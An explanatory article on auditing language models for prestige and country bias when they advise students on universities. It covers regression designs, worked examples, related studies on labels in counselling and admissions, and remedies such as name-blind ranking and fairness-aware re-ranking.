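An auditor can make the practical facts equal in the request and measure how much of the model's country preference remains. The auditor might state, for example, that fees after a scholarship are the same in both countries, that the student already has permission to study and work in either, and that her profession recognises both degrees.

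### Adding evidence beside the name

If a model uses a name only to fill in for missing information about quality, supplying that information should make the name matter less. MacLeod and colleagues studied a real version of this test among employers in Colombia. From 2004 to 2007, the country introduced national exams for students finishing degrees in 55 fields, such as economics and dentistry, and many graduates began to list their results on their CVs. Students in other subjects, including music and anthropology, had no such exam until 2009, so they served as a comparison group.

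A college's reputation here means its graduates' average score on the national admission exam. Before the new exams, graduates of more reputable colleges earned more than others with the same admission score. The new exams reduced this advantage, and pay began to follow people's own admission scores more closely. Employers had apparently been using the college's name to guess at graduates' ability, and relied on it less once they had better evidence.

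MacLeod and colleagues' model of hiring shows how far the name's influence should fall. For a new graduate, the weight on reputation is:

weight on reputation = R ÷ (R + Y)

R is the precision of reputation as a sign of skill, and Y is the precision of everything else the employer knows about the graduate. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a more reliable signal has a higher precision. If R and Y are both 1, reputation gets half the weight. If the exam raises Y to 3, reputation gets a quarter. The weight approaches zero as the other evidence improves, but stays above zero while that evidence is imperfect. An adviser can therefore reasonably keep a small preference for a famous university, particularly if the completion rate beside the name comes from only 30 students.

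The Colombian results are also a reason to expect some of the preference to remain, because the link between college reputation and pay grew stronger as graduates gained experience. If reputation were only a sign of ability, the link should have weakened as employers saw how well people worked. Reputable colleges may teach better or provide contacts that become more useful over time, but the data could not show which.

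For university advice, the test would compare requests that give only a university's name and country with requests that also give evidence of quality. This regression extends the one for the crossed design:

score = a + (b × P) + (c × C) + E × [d + (q × Q) + (f × P) + (g × C)] + university + student + remaining variation

P (prestige) and C (country) take the same values of +½ and −½ as before. E is 1 if the request contains evidence of quality and 0 if it doesn't. Q is the quality shown, such as the completion rate measured from the average of all the programmes in the test. The coefficients mean:

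| Coefficient | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| a | The average score when the model sees only names and countries |
| b | The prestige gap when the model sees only names and countries |
| c | The country gap when the model sees only names and countries |
| d | The change in the average score when evidence of average quality appears |
| q | The rise in the score for each extra unit of quality shown |
| f | The change in the prestige gap when evidence appears |
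| g | The change in the country gap when evidence appears |

The reputation premium, b + f, is the prestige gap that remains when the evidence for two programmes is the same. The corresponding country gap is c + g. If f is negative and about as large as b, the model was mostly using the name as a substitute for missing information. The auditor also needs to check q. If q is close to zero, the model has ignored the evidence, and the auditor has learned little about how the model would treat evidence it did use.

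Another version of the request should add an equally long description made up of useless details, such as the size of the campus. Without it, auditors can't tell whether a gap shrank because of the useful details or because a longer description drew attention away from the name.

### Two nursing programmes in Edinburgh

Imagine that an auditor asks a model to score nursing degrees at the University of Edinburgh and Edinburgh Napier University, a less famous university in the same city. The location, visa rules and local job market are the same for both. The auditor makes up the completion rates and tells the model that fees and graduates' job outcomes are equal. These invented results show how the calculation works:

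| What the model sees | Edinburgh | Edinburgh Napier | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names only | 8.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 85% of students complete each degree | 8.2 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| 80% complete at Edinburgh, 90% at Napier | 7.8 | 8.2 | −0.4 |

When the model sees only the universities' names, the prestige gap b is 1.4 points. When it also sees equal evidence about them, the gap falls to 0.4, so f is −1.0. About 70 per cent of the original preference was therefore a substitute for missing information, and the remaining 0.4 points are the reputation premium.

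In the last row, moving five percentage points of completion from Edinburgh to Napier changes each score by 0.4, so q is 0.08 per point. The famous name's premium of 0.4 therefore raises a university's score as much as a completion rate five points higher would. This comparison is more useful than a gap of 0.4 on an arbitrary scale, because a student can decide whether she would make the same trade.

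The remaining 0.4 points are not necessarily a mistake. They may reflect an expectation that the better-known name will help with jobs abroad, which the figures didn't cover. That explanation is much weaker if the student has said she will work in Edinburgh and only wants to qualify. The auditor should also swap the figures between the universities, since the model may rely on real completion rates from its training data instead of the invented ones.

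### Quality measures that depend on reputation or wealth

Real figures are harder to interpret than invented ones because they may already reflect the effects of prestige and country. In Sekhri's study of Indian students, those who attended a prestigious college earned more but did not get better marks. If an auditor measured teaching quality by salary, the measure would include some of the earnings that come from a college's name, and a model that favoured prestigious colleges for their names would seem to be favouring good teaching.

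Salaries also depend on a country's wealth. A graduate in Boston will usually earn more than an equally skilled graduate in Kuala Lumpur because American wages are higher. If Q is a salary in dollars, it rises with C, and a preference for rich countries can appear in the regression as an effect of quality. Comparing graduates' pay with that of similar workers in the same country would partly correct for this. But a student who plans to emigrate may care about the salary in dollars, so the right measure again depends on the student.

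Some measures of quality are circular. Chetty and colleagues define a prestigious firm as one that employs an especially large share of Ivy-Plus graduates without paying exceptionally high wages. This definition suits their question about which colleges help students get jobs at those firms. As a general measure of college quality, it would favour Ivy-Plus colleges partly because firms count as prestigious for employing their graduates.

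Completion rates have a different problem, since students with good earlier schooling and enough money are more likely to finish wherever they go. MacLeod and colleagues make a similar point about employers, who see how skilled a college's graduates are but can't easily tell how much of that skill the college taught and how much the students had when they arrived.

Differences in student intake matter even in the example with equal outcomes. Suppose 85 per cent of students complete the degree at both Edinburgh and Napier, but Edinburgh admits students with much higher grades. Napier has then probably done more for its students, and a careful adviser might score it higher, so a gap of zero between the scores would be too generous to Edinburgh. The auditor can avoid this by giving results for comparable students, such as "Of students who entered with these grades, 85 per cent completed the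 degree."

### What extra information did in school counselling

The school-counselling experiment by Adamczyk and colleagues offers some evidence that models behave as the added-information test assumes. They collected 243,000 responses from six models, including GPT-5.2. They gave the invented pupils 14 different social labels, such as "affluent" or "first-generation", and compared each with an otherwise identical "student" who had no label.

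They also varied how much information they gave the model about each pupil. Some descriptions were vague, such as "hardworking and engaged" or "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged". Others gave a concrete record, such as average grades and 88 per cent attendance. The mean gap between labelled and unlabelled pupils was 0.19 points on a four-point scale with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete records.

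The limits of the scale could explain part of this drop, but probably not all of it. If excellent grades earn every pupil the highest answer, the labels can't make a difference. But the gaps were also small for pupils with average records, whose answers could have moved either way.

Vague information could not replace a record. When a description was vague and negative, the models rated nearly every labelled group higher than the unlabelled student, as if to compensate for the label. A university's marketing phrases might affect advice in similarly odd ways, so an auditor should test them separately from completion rates.

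When pupils had average records, DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled pupils a mean of 0.29 points higher, while the other models' gaps moved towards zero. Concrete information could also reverse a gap. The models were more likely to blame a lack of effort for immigrant pupils' difficulties than for the unlabelled student's when given vague praise, but less likely when given average grades and attendance.

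These results all concern the student's background. The experiment didn't vary the university, so it can't show whether completion rates would reduce a model's preference for a famous one. The closest result on university names comes from the journal experiment, where the gap between MIT and Guayaquil was much smaller for applicants who had published in *Nature*. But that was also an evaluation task, and the evidence was about the applicant rather than the university.

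### First-generation applicants

A label can still affect a model's decision when the model also has a detailed record of the applicant. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, asked four small open models to act as admissions officers at 60 American colleges. The models accepted or rejected 30,000 invented applicants after seeing their grades, SAT scores, activities and awards. The profiles also stated whether applicants were first-generation students (roughly, those whose parents had not completed college) and whether they qualified for a fee waiver because of low income.

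The models favoured first-generation applicants over others with similar academic performance. The table gives odds ratios, which show how many times higher the odds of admission were:

| Model | First-generation, decision only | First-generation, with a short explanation | One-fifth higher in academic performance, decision only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 1.89 | 1.38 | 2.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.75 | 3.54 | 2.94 |
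| Qwen 2 | 10.30 | 7.22 | 2.45 |
| Llama 3.1 | not estimated | 3.38 | not estimated |

For an applicant with a 20 per cent chance of admission, first-generation status would raise that chance to about 32 per cent with Gemma and 72 per cent with Qwen. Moving up one-fifth of the applicant pool in academic performance had a larger effect than first-generation status on Gemma's decisions, but a much smaller one on Qwen's. The first column has no estimate for Llama because it rejected almost everyone when it gave only a decision.

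Nghiem and colleagues built realistic links between family income, grades and activities into the applicant profiles, rather than changing one detail in otherwise identical profiles, and used a regression to separate the effects. The exact ratios therefore depend on how well that regression adjusts for academic performance, but small differences in grades are unlikely to explain effects as large as Mistral's and Qwen's.

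According to the paper's abstract, asking for an explanation strengthened the preference for disadvantaged applicants, but the odds ratios are more mixed. The advantage for first-generation students fell in all three models with both estimates, while the advantage for applicants with a fee waiver rose in Gemma and Qwen and fell in Mistral.

In the counselling experiment, labels seem to have mattered mostly when better information was missing. Here the models had the grades and still gave weight to the label, perhaps because they treated good grades as a greater achievement for someone with fewer advantages. Their explanations often cited first-generation status in an applicant's favour, though a model's explanation does not reliably show how it reached its decision.

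A university's name could affect a model's advice for either of two reasons. If the model uses "Edinburgh" to guess at the completion rate, stating the rate should remove most of the name's effect. If the model treats a famous degree as worth having for its own sake, the effect could remain however much evidence about teaching it is given. An auditor could tell these apart by adding the student's own view of prestige. If the student says that she doesn't care about a famous name and the completion rates are equal, neither reason applies.

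## What changes the advice

A student who dislikes a skewed list can ask for a different one. *Where Should I Study?* tested this by adding "Suggest universities that are regionally accessible from my location" to the basic request. The invented students gave a nationality but no location, so the models had to guess where they lived. And "accessible" could mean close, cheap or easy to get into.

These are the results before and after the change, with reputation and accessibility (which is based on distance) both on a scale from 0 to 1:

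| | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries named | 22 → 37 | 61 → 60 | 27 → 43 |
| Different universities | 96 → 129 | 481 → 382 | 229 → 257 |
| Average reputation | 0.59 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.54 | 0.74 → 0.50 |
| Average accessibility | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.31 → 0.40 | 0.18 → 0.17 |

Gemma and Mistral named more countries even though they made about an eighth fewer recommendations, so longer lists can't explain the wider spread. Llama's recommendations doubled from 13,176 to 26,794, but it named a fifth fewer universities, so it recommended each one about 70 times on average instead of 27. The paper doesn't explain why Llama's total doubled.

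A student using Llama would get universities closer to home but lose many of the famous ones. With Mistral, the average reputation of her recommended universities would fall by a third, and they would be, if anything, slightly less accessible. A lower reputation score doesn't necessarily mean lower quality, because a university outside the QS table scores zero however well it teaches. Llama's average would have fallen just as far if about a third of its recommendations had switched to unranked universities and the rest had stayed the same.

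The results for individual countries are erratic. Gemma's geographic scores for Ghana and Nigeria rose from zero, but India and Brazil still scored zero in all three models, even though some of the students asking were Indian or Brazilian. South Africa's score fell from at least 0.84 to zero in all three. It is hard to see why a request for nearby universities would remove South African ones, especially when some of the students were South African. These scores need checking, because they may reflect an error in matching names to the reference list.

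According to the paper, famous Western universities still dominated the lists. Mentioning a strong academic record didn't remove the bias either, and women with an engineering background still got many suggestions in social policy. A more reliable remedy probably has to change how the system chooses universities rather than how the student asks.

### Ranking programmes without their names

In an evaluation task, the obvious remedy is to hide the university's name. Two studies of other kinds of recommendation suggest how much a name can matter. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave three models sets of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, one real and nine invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials, compared with about 67 for an even spread. This is an extreme test, since a shopper might reasonably avoid a brand that nobody has heard of, whereas little-known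 universities do exist. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that labels such as an affiliation with MIT or Google DeepMind made models choose the right option less often. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell the most, by 32.5 per cent.

An adviser can't hide the name completely, because the student needs to know where to apply. But a system can rank programmes first and reveal their names afterwards:

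1. Take the programmes from an official register or a similar database. If a model supplies the candidates from memory, it may leave out little-known universities before the ranking starts.
2. Remove programmes that the student can't use, such as those taught in a language she doesn't speak.
3. Replace each university's name with a code, and remove its city, rank and marketing text.
4. Check that the model can't guess the university from what remains. An exact fee or student count could give a university away, just as the text of some papers gave away their authors in the peer-review experiment. Rounding the figures makes this harder.
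5. Have the model score each programme against the student's aims, in a separate request for each so that the order can't matter.
6. Save the ranking and then restore the names. The model can now explain the list but can't reorder it.
7. Let the student change the order. If a famous name matters to her, she can say so and decide how much weight it should get.

Hiding the country is harder, because some facts about it should affect the advice. The system can work these out before the scoring and give the model only the results, such as "total cost after aid: $14,000 a year" or "two years' permission to work", without naming the country.

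*A Hybrid Machine Learning Approach for Graduate Admission Prediction* (2026) describes a system that helps applicants rejected by their chosen university. It finds universities that offer the same programme and fit the applicant's grades, budget and preferred countries, then recommends the five with the highest predicted chance of admission. This avoids asking a language model to name universities, but it favours those that are easy to get into, whether or not their programmes are good.

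Hiding university names during ranking would remove the reputation premium only from that step. Reputation could still influence the result through the data, for example if the system measured teaching by graduates' salaries. No study described here has tested the full procedure on university advice.

### Asking the student first

To filter and score programmes, the system needs information about what the student wants. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) suggests that stating a consumer's needs may lead a model to recommend brands it would otherwise omit. The same might happen with universities. A student who asks for a taught master's in water engineering for under $10,000 a year gives the model criteria other than fame.

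Chatbots' answers already include some of the right questions. In Education Next's *Hey, Claude, Should I Go To College?*, ChatGPT listed questions about career aims, enjoyment of study and finances for the person to think about. The person's replies can change a list of universities only if the model has them before it recommends anything.

A long questionnaire might put students off. *hoBIT* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an adviser for a college at Korea University that asks only for the details each question requires, such as the student's department or year of entry, and uses them to find the rules that apply. It outperformed several other retrieval systems, and students preferred it. But its task was to find the correct rule within one university, which is easier to check than advice on which university to choose.

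There is less evidence on recommendations. *AI-Augmented Advising* (Lekan and Pardos, 2025) asked 33 American students who had not yet chosen a major about their interests and goals, then gave their answers to both GPT-4 and university advisers. *AdvisorX* (2025) reports that the advisers rated GPT-4's suggestions favourably, but that GPT-4 matched the adviser's own choice for only a third of the students. Several majors may suit one student, so a suggestion that differs from the adviser's isn't necessarily wrong.

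The system's questions also affect its advice. A budget in dollars is more useful than a class label, and in the school-counselling experiment, concrete details about pupils reduced the effect of such labels. The system should ask whether the budget is before or after scholarships, because a strict limit on advertised fees would exclude universities that might offer the student a full scholarship. It should also ask whether she wants to stay near home instead of inferring this from her nationality.

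### Retrieving data on programmes

Models can't reliably supply the figures themselves. In an evaluation for the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation, Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez found that models explained concepts well but answered much less well when they had to find specific data, such as the earnings of one programme's graduates. *Enhancing Admission Inquiry Responses with Fine-Tuned Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model relying on its training alone may also confuse one university with another.

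The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which works like web search but can draw on a fixed collection of official records, which keeps out marketing pages and league tables. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent RAG for Real-World University Admissions Counseling* (Nguyen-Duc et al., 2025) describes a system that also divides the work, with one part searching for information, another calculating the applicant's exam score, and a third answering questions such as which programmes that score is high enough for.

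These advisers mostly answer questions about one institution's rules and courses. They show how to give a model better facts, but not whether those facts would lead it to recommend a wider range of universities.

Retrieval could even make the lists narrower. Some countries publish completion rates and graduate earnings for individual programmes, while others publish little. If the system drops programmes with missing figures, or the model treats missing figures as a bad sign, universities in countries that publish little will be recommended less often, however good they are. An auditor can test for this by deleting one figure from a strong programme's record and measuring how far the programme falls down the list.

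### Re-ranking to limit concentration

Even with good data, small differences in score can fill every list with universities from the same two countries. A re-ranking step takes a longer list and swaps some of the top choices for others that are nearly as good. *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (Liu and Burke, 2018) proposes an early version that balances accuracy against the range of providers and allows for how much variety each user will accept.

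Suppose a system recommends three programmes to each of four students, and 10 of the 12 are American or British. The developer wants no more than 8, a target that might come from a baseline matched by rank. These are the cheapest swaps available for each student, on a ten-point scale:

| Student | Programme removed | Programme added | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghanaian | United States, 8.3 | South Africa, 8.2 | 0.1 |
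| Indian | United Kingdom, 8.1 | India, 7.8 | 0.3 |
| Australian | United Kingdom, 7.9 | Germany, 7.4 | 0.5 |
| Chilean | United States, 8.8 | Chile, 7.6 | 1.2 |

The system makes the swaps with the smallest losses until it reaches the target. Here it needs only two, for the Ghanaian and Indian students, with a total loss of 0.4 points. Under a rule that every student must get a university outside the United States and Britain, the Chilean student could have lost 1.2 points.

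This example follows the method that Gómez, Shui Zhang and colleagues tested in *Enabling Cross-continent Provider Fairness in Educational Recommender Systems* on 12,472 online courses and the ratings of almost 300,000 learners. They grouped the courses by the teacher's continent. A simple recommender that always suggested the most popular courses gave 72 per cent of its recommendations to North American courses, which made up only 53 per cent of the total, and none to courses from Africa or South America. It used no information about continents, so popularity alone can produce a strong geographic skew.

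Re-ranking brought each continent's share almost exactly to its target but slightly lowered ranking quality, which is higher when the courses a learner went on to rate appear near the top. For the most accurate recommender, ranking quality fell from 0.207 to 0.201 when the target was each continent's share of ratings, and to 0.195 when the target was its share of courses.

A later version also tried to respect the preferences of learners from each continent. In *Enhancing recommender systems with provider fairness through preference distribution awareness*, Gómez, Contreras and colleagues (2025) report that balancing only the teachers' continents lowered the best recommender's quality from 0.205 to 0.204, while also accounting for learners' preferences lowered it to 0.189. The full method lowered another recommender's quality by 13 per cent, so the loss isn't always negligible.

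An unsuitable recommendation could do more harm for degrees, since a student who gets an unsuitable online course can try another. The tests also involved balancing continents rather than countries. The earlier study describes balancing 74 countries as unfeasible because 20 of them supplied about 90 per cent of the courses, and it includes a warning that the United States could still dominate North America's share.

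Re-ranking also can't promote an Indian university if the longer list has none, which is another reason to start from a register. A system that balances only countries may still pick the most famous university in each one, so a developer who also wants to reduce the preference for prestige needs a separate target for it.

### Overcorrection

In the worked example, both changes affected students from poorer countries, and each replaced a university in a rich country with one on the student's own continent. The Australian student's list stayed the same. A system could reach its target this way for thousands of students. Its overall figures would look better, but students from poorer countries would hear about fewer universities on other continents.

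The student score in *Where Should I Study?* could encourage this if developers tried to maximise it. The paper proposes using its scores to compare new versions of a model before release. But suppose a student can choose between a university at home ranked 1,100th in the world and the top-ranked university 7,000 kilometres away. With equal academic match, these are the sums of accessibility and reputation:

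| Student's economic class | Home university | Top-ranked university |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08 | 0.50 + 1.00 = 1.50 |
| Low | 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08 | 0.001 + 1.00 = 1.00 |

The score favours the world's top-ranked university for the richer student and the 1,100th-ranked for the poorer one, even if the top-ranked university would be free for the poorer student.

Models may already lean this way without any correction. When Adamczyk and colleagues asked models about pupils' plans after graduation and described each pupil only by a social label, the models rated low-income pupils 0.59 points below an unlabelled student on a four-point scale, and affluent pupils 0.39 points above. Web search may not help, since Powers (2026) reports in *How Online Algorithms Rig the College Search Process* that search engines steer American students with fewer resources towards colleges with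 worse outcomes. Yet Dale and Krueger found that students from poorer families were among those who gained most from selective colleges.

In He's article, a Guangzhou driver's son who grew up in Shanxi, in northern China, dreams of studying in Shenzhen, in the far south. An adviser that assumed a family with little money wanted somewhere close would have suggested the universities they already knew rather than ones in Shenzhen.

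A safer rule is to favour nearby or less selective universities only when the student asks for them or states limits that require them. The system could also include at least one ambitious choice on every list, with the scholarship she would need and its deadline, so she can judge the odds herself.

### What to measure before and after

An auditor should send the same students' requests to the same model with and without the change, many times each, and compare more than the number of countries:

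| What to measure | Problem it could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Each country's share, compared with a baseline matched by rank | One favoured country has replaced another |
| Shares of top-100, lower-ranked and unranked universities | The new countries are represented only by their most famous universities |
| Different universities named, and recommendations per answer | The variety comes only from longer lists |
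| Share of programmes that fit the student's budget, language and grades | The list is wider but less useful |
| Errors and unsupported claims | The model invents fees or deadlines for little-known universities |
| All of these by the student's nationality and income | Only poorer students' options have changed |
| Prestige and country gaps when the evidence is equal | A quota has hidden the preference without reducing it |

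To measure errors, the auditor could use Daitx and Amar's method of grading each answer as correct, partial or wrong and checking separately for claims that the evidence doesn't support. Measuring errors matters more as the lists widen, because the model was probably trained on less text about the universities it is adding.

An auditor who adds a sentence to the prompt also needs to test a version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Otherwise, the auditor can't tell whether Llama's extra recommendations came from the request for nearby universities or would have followed any added sentence.
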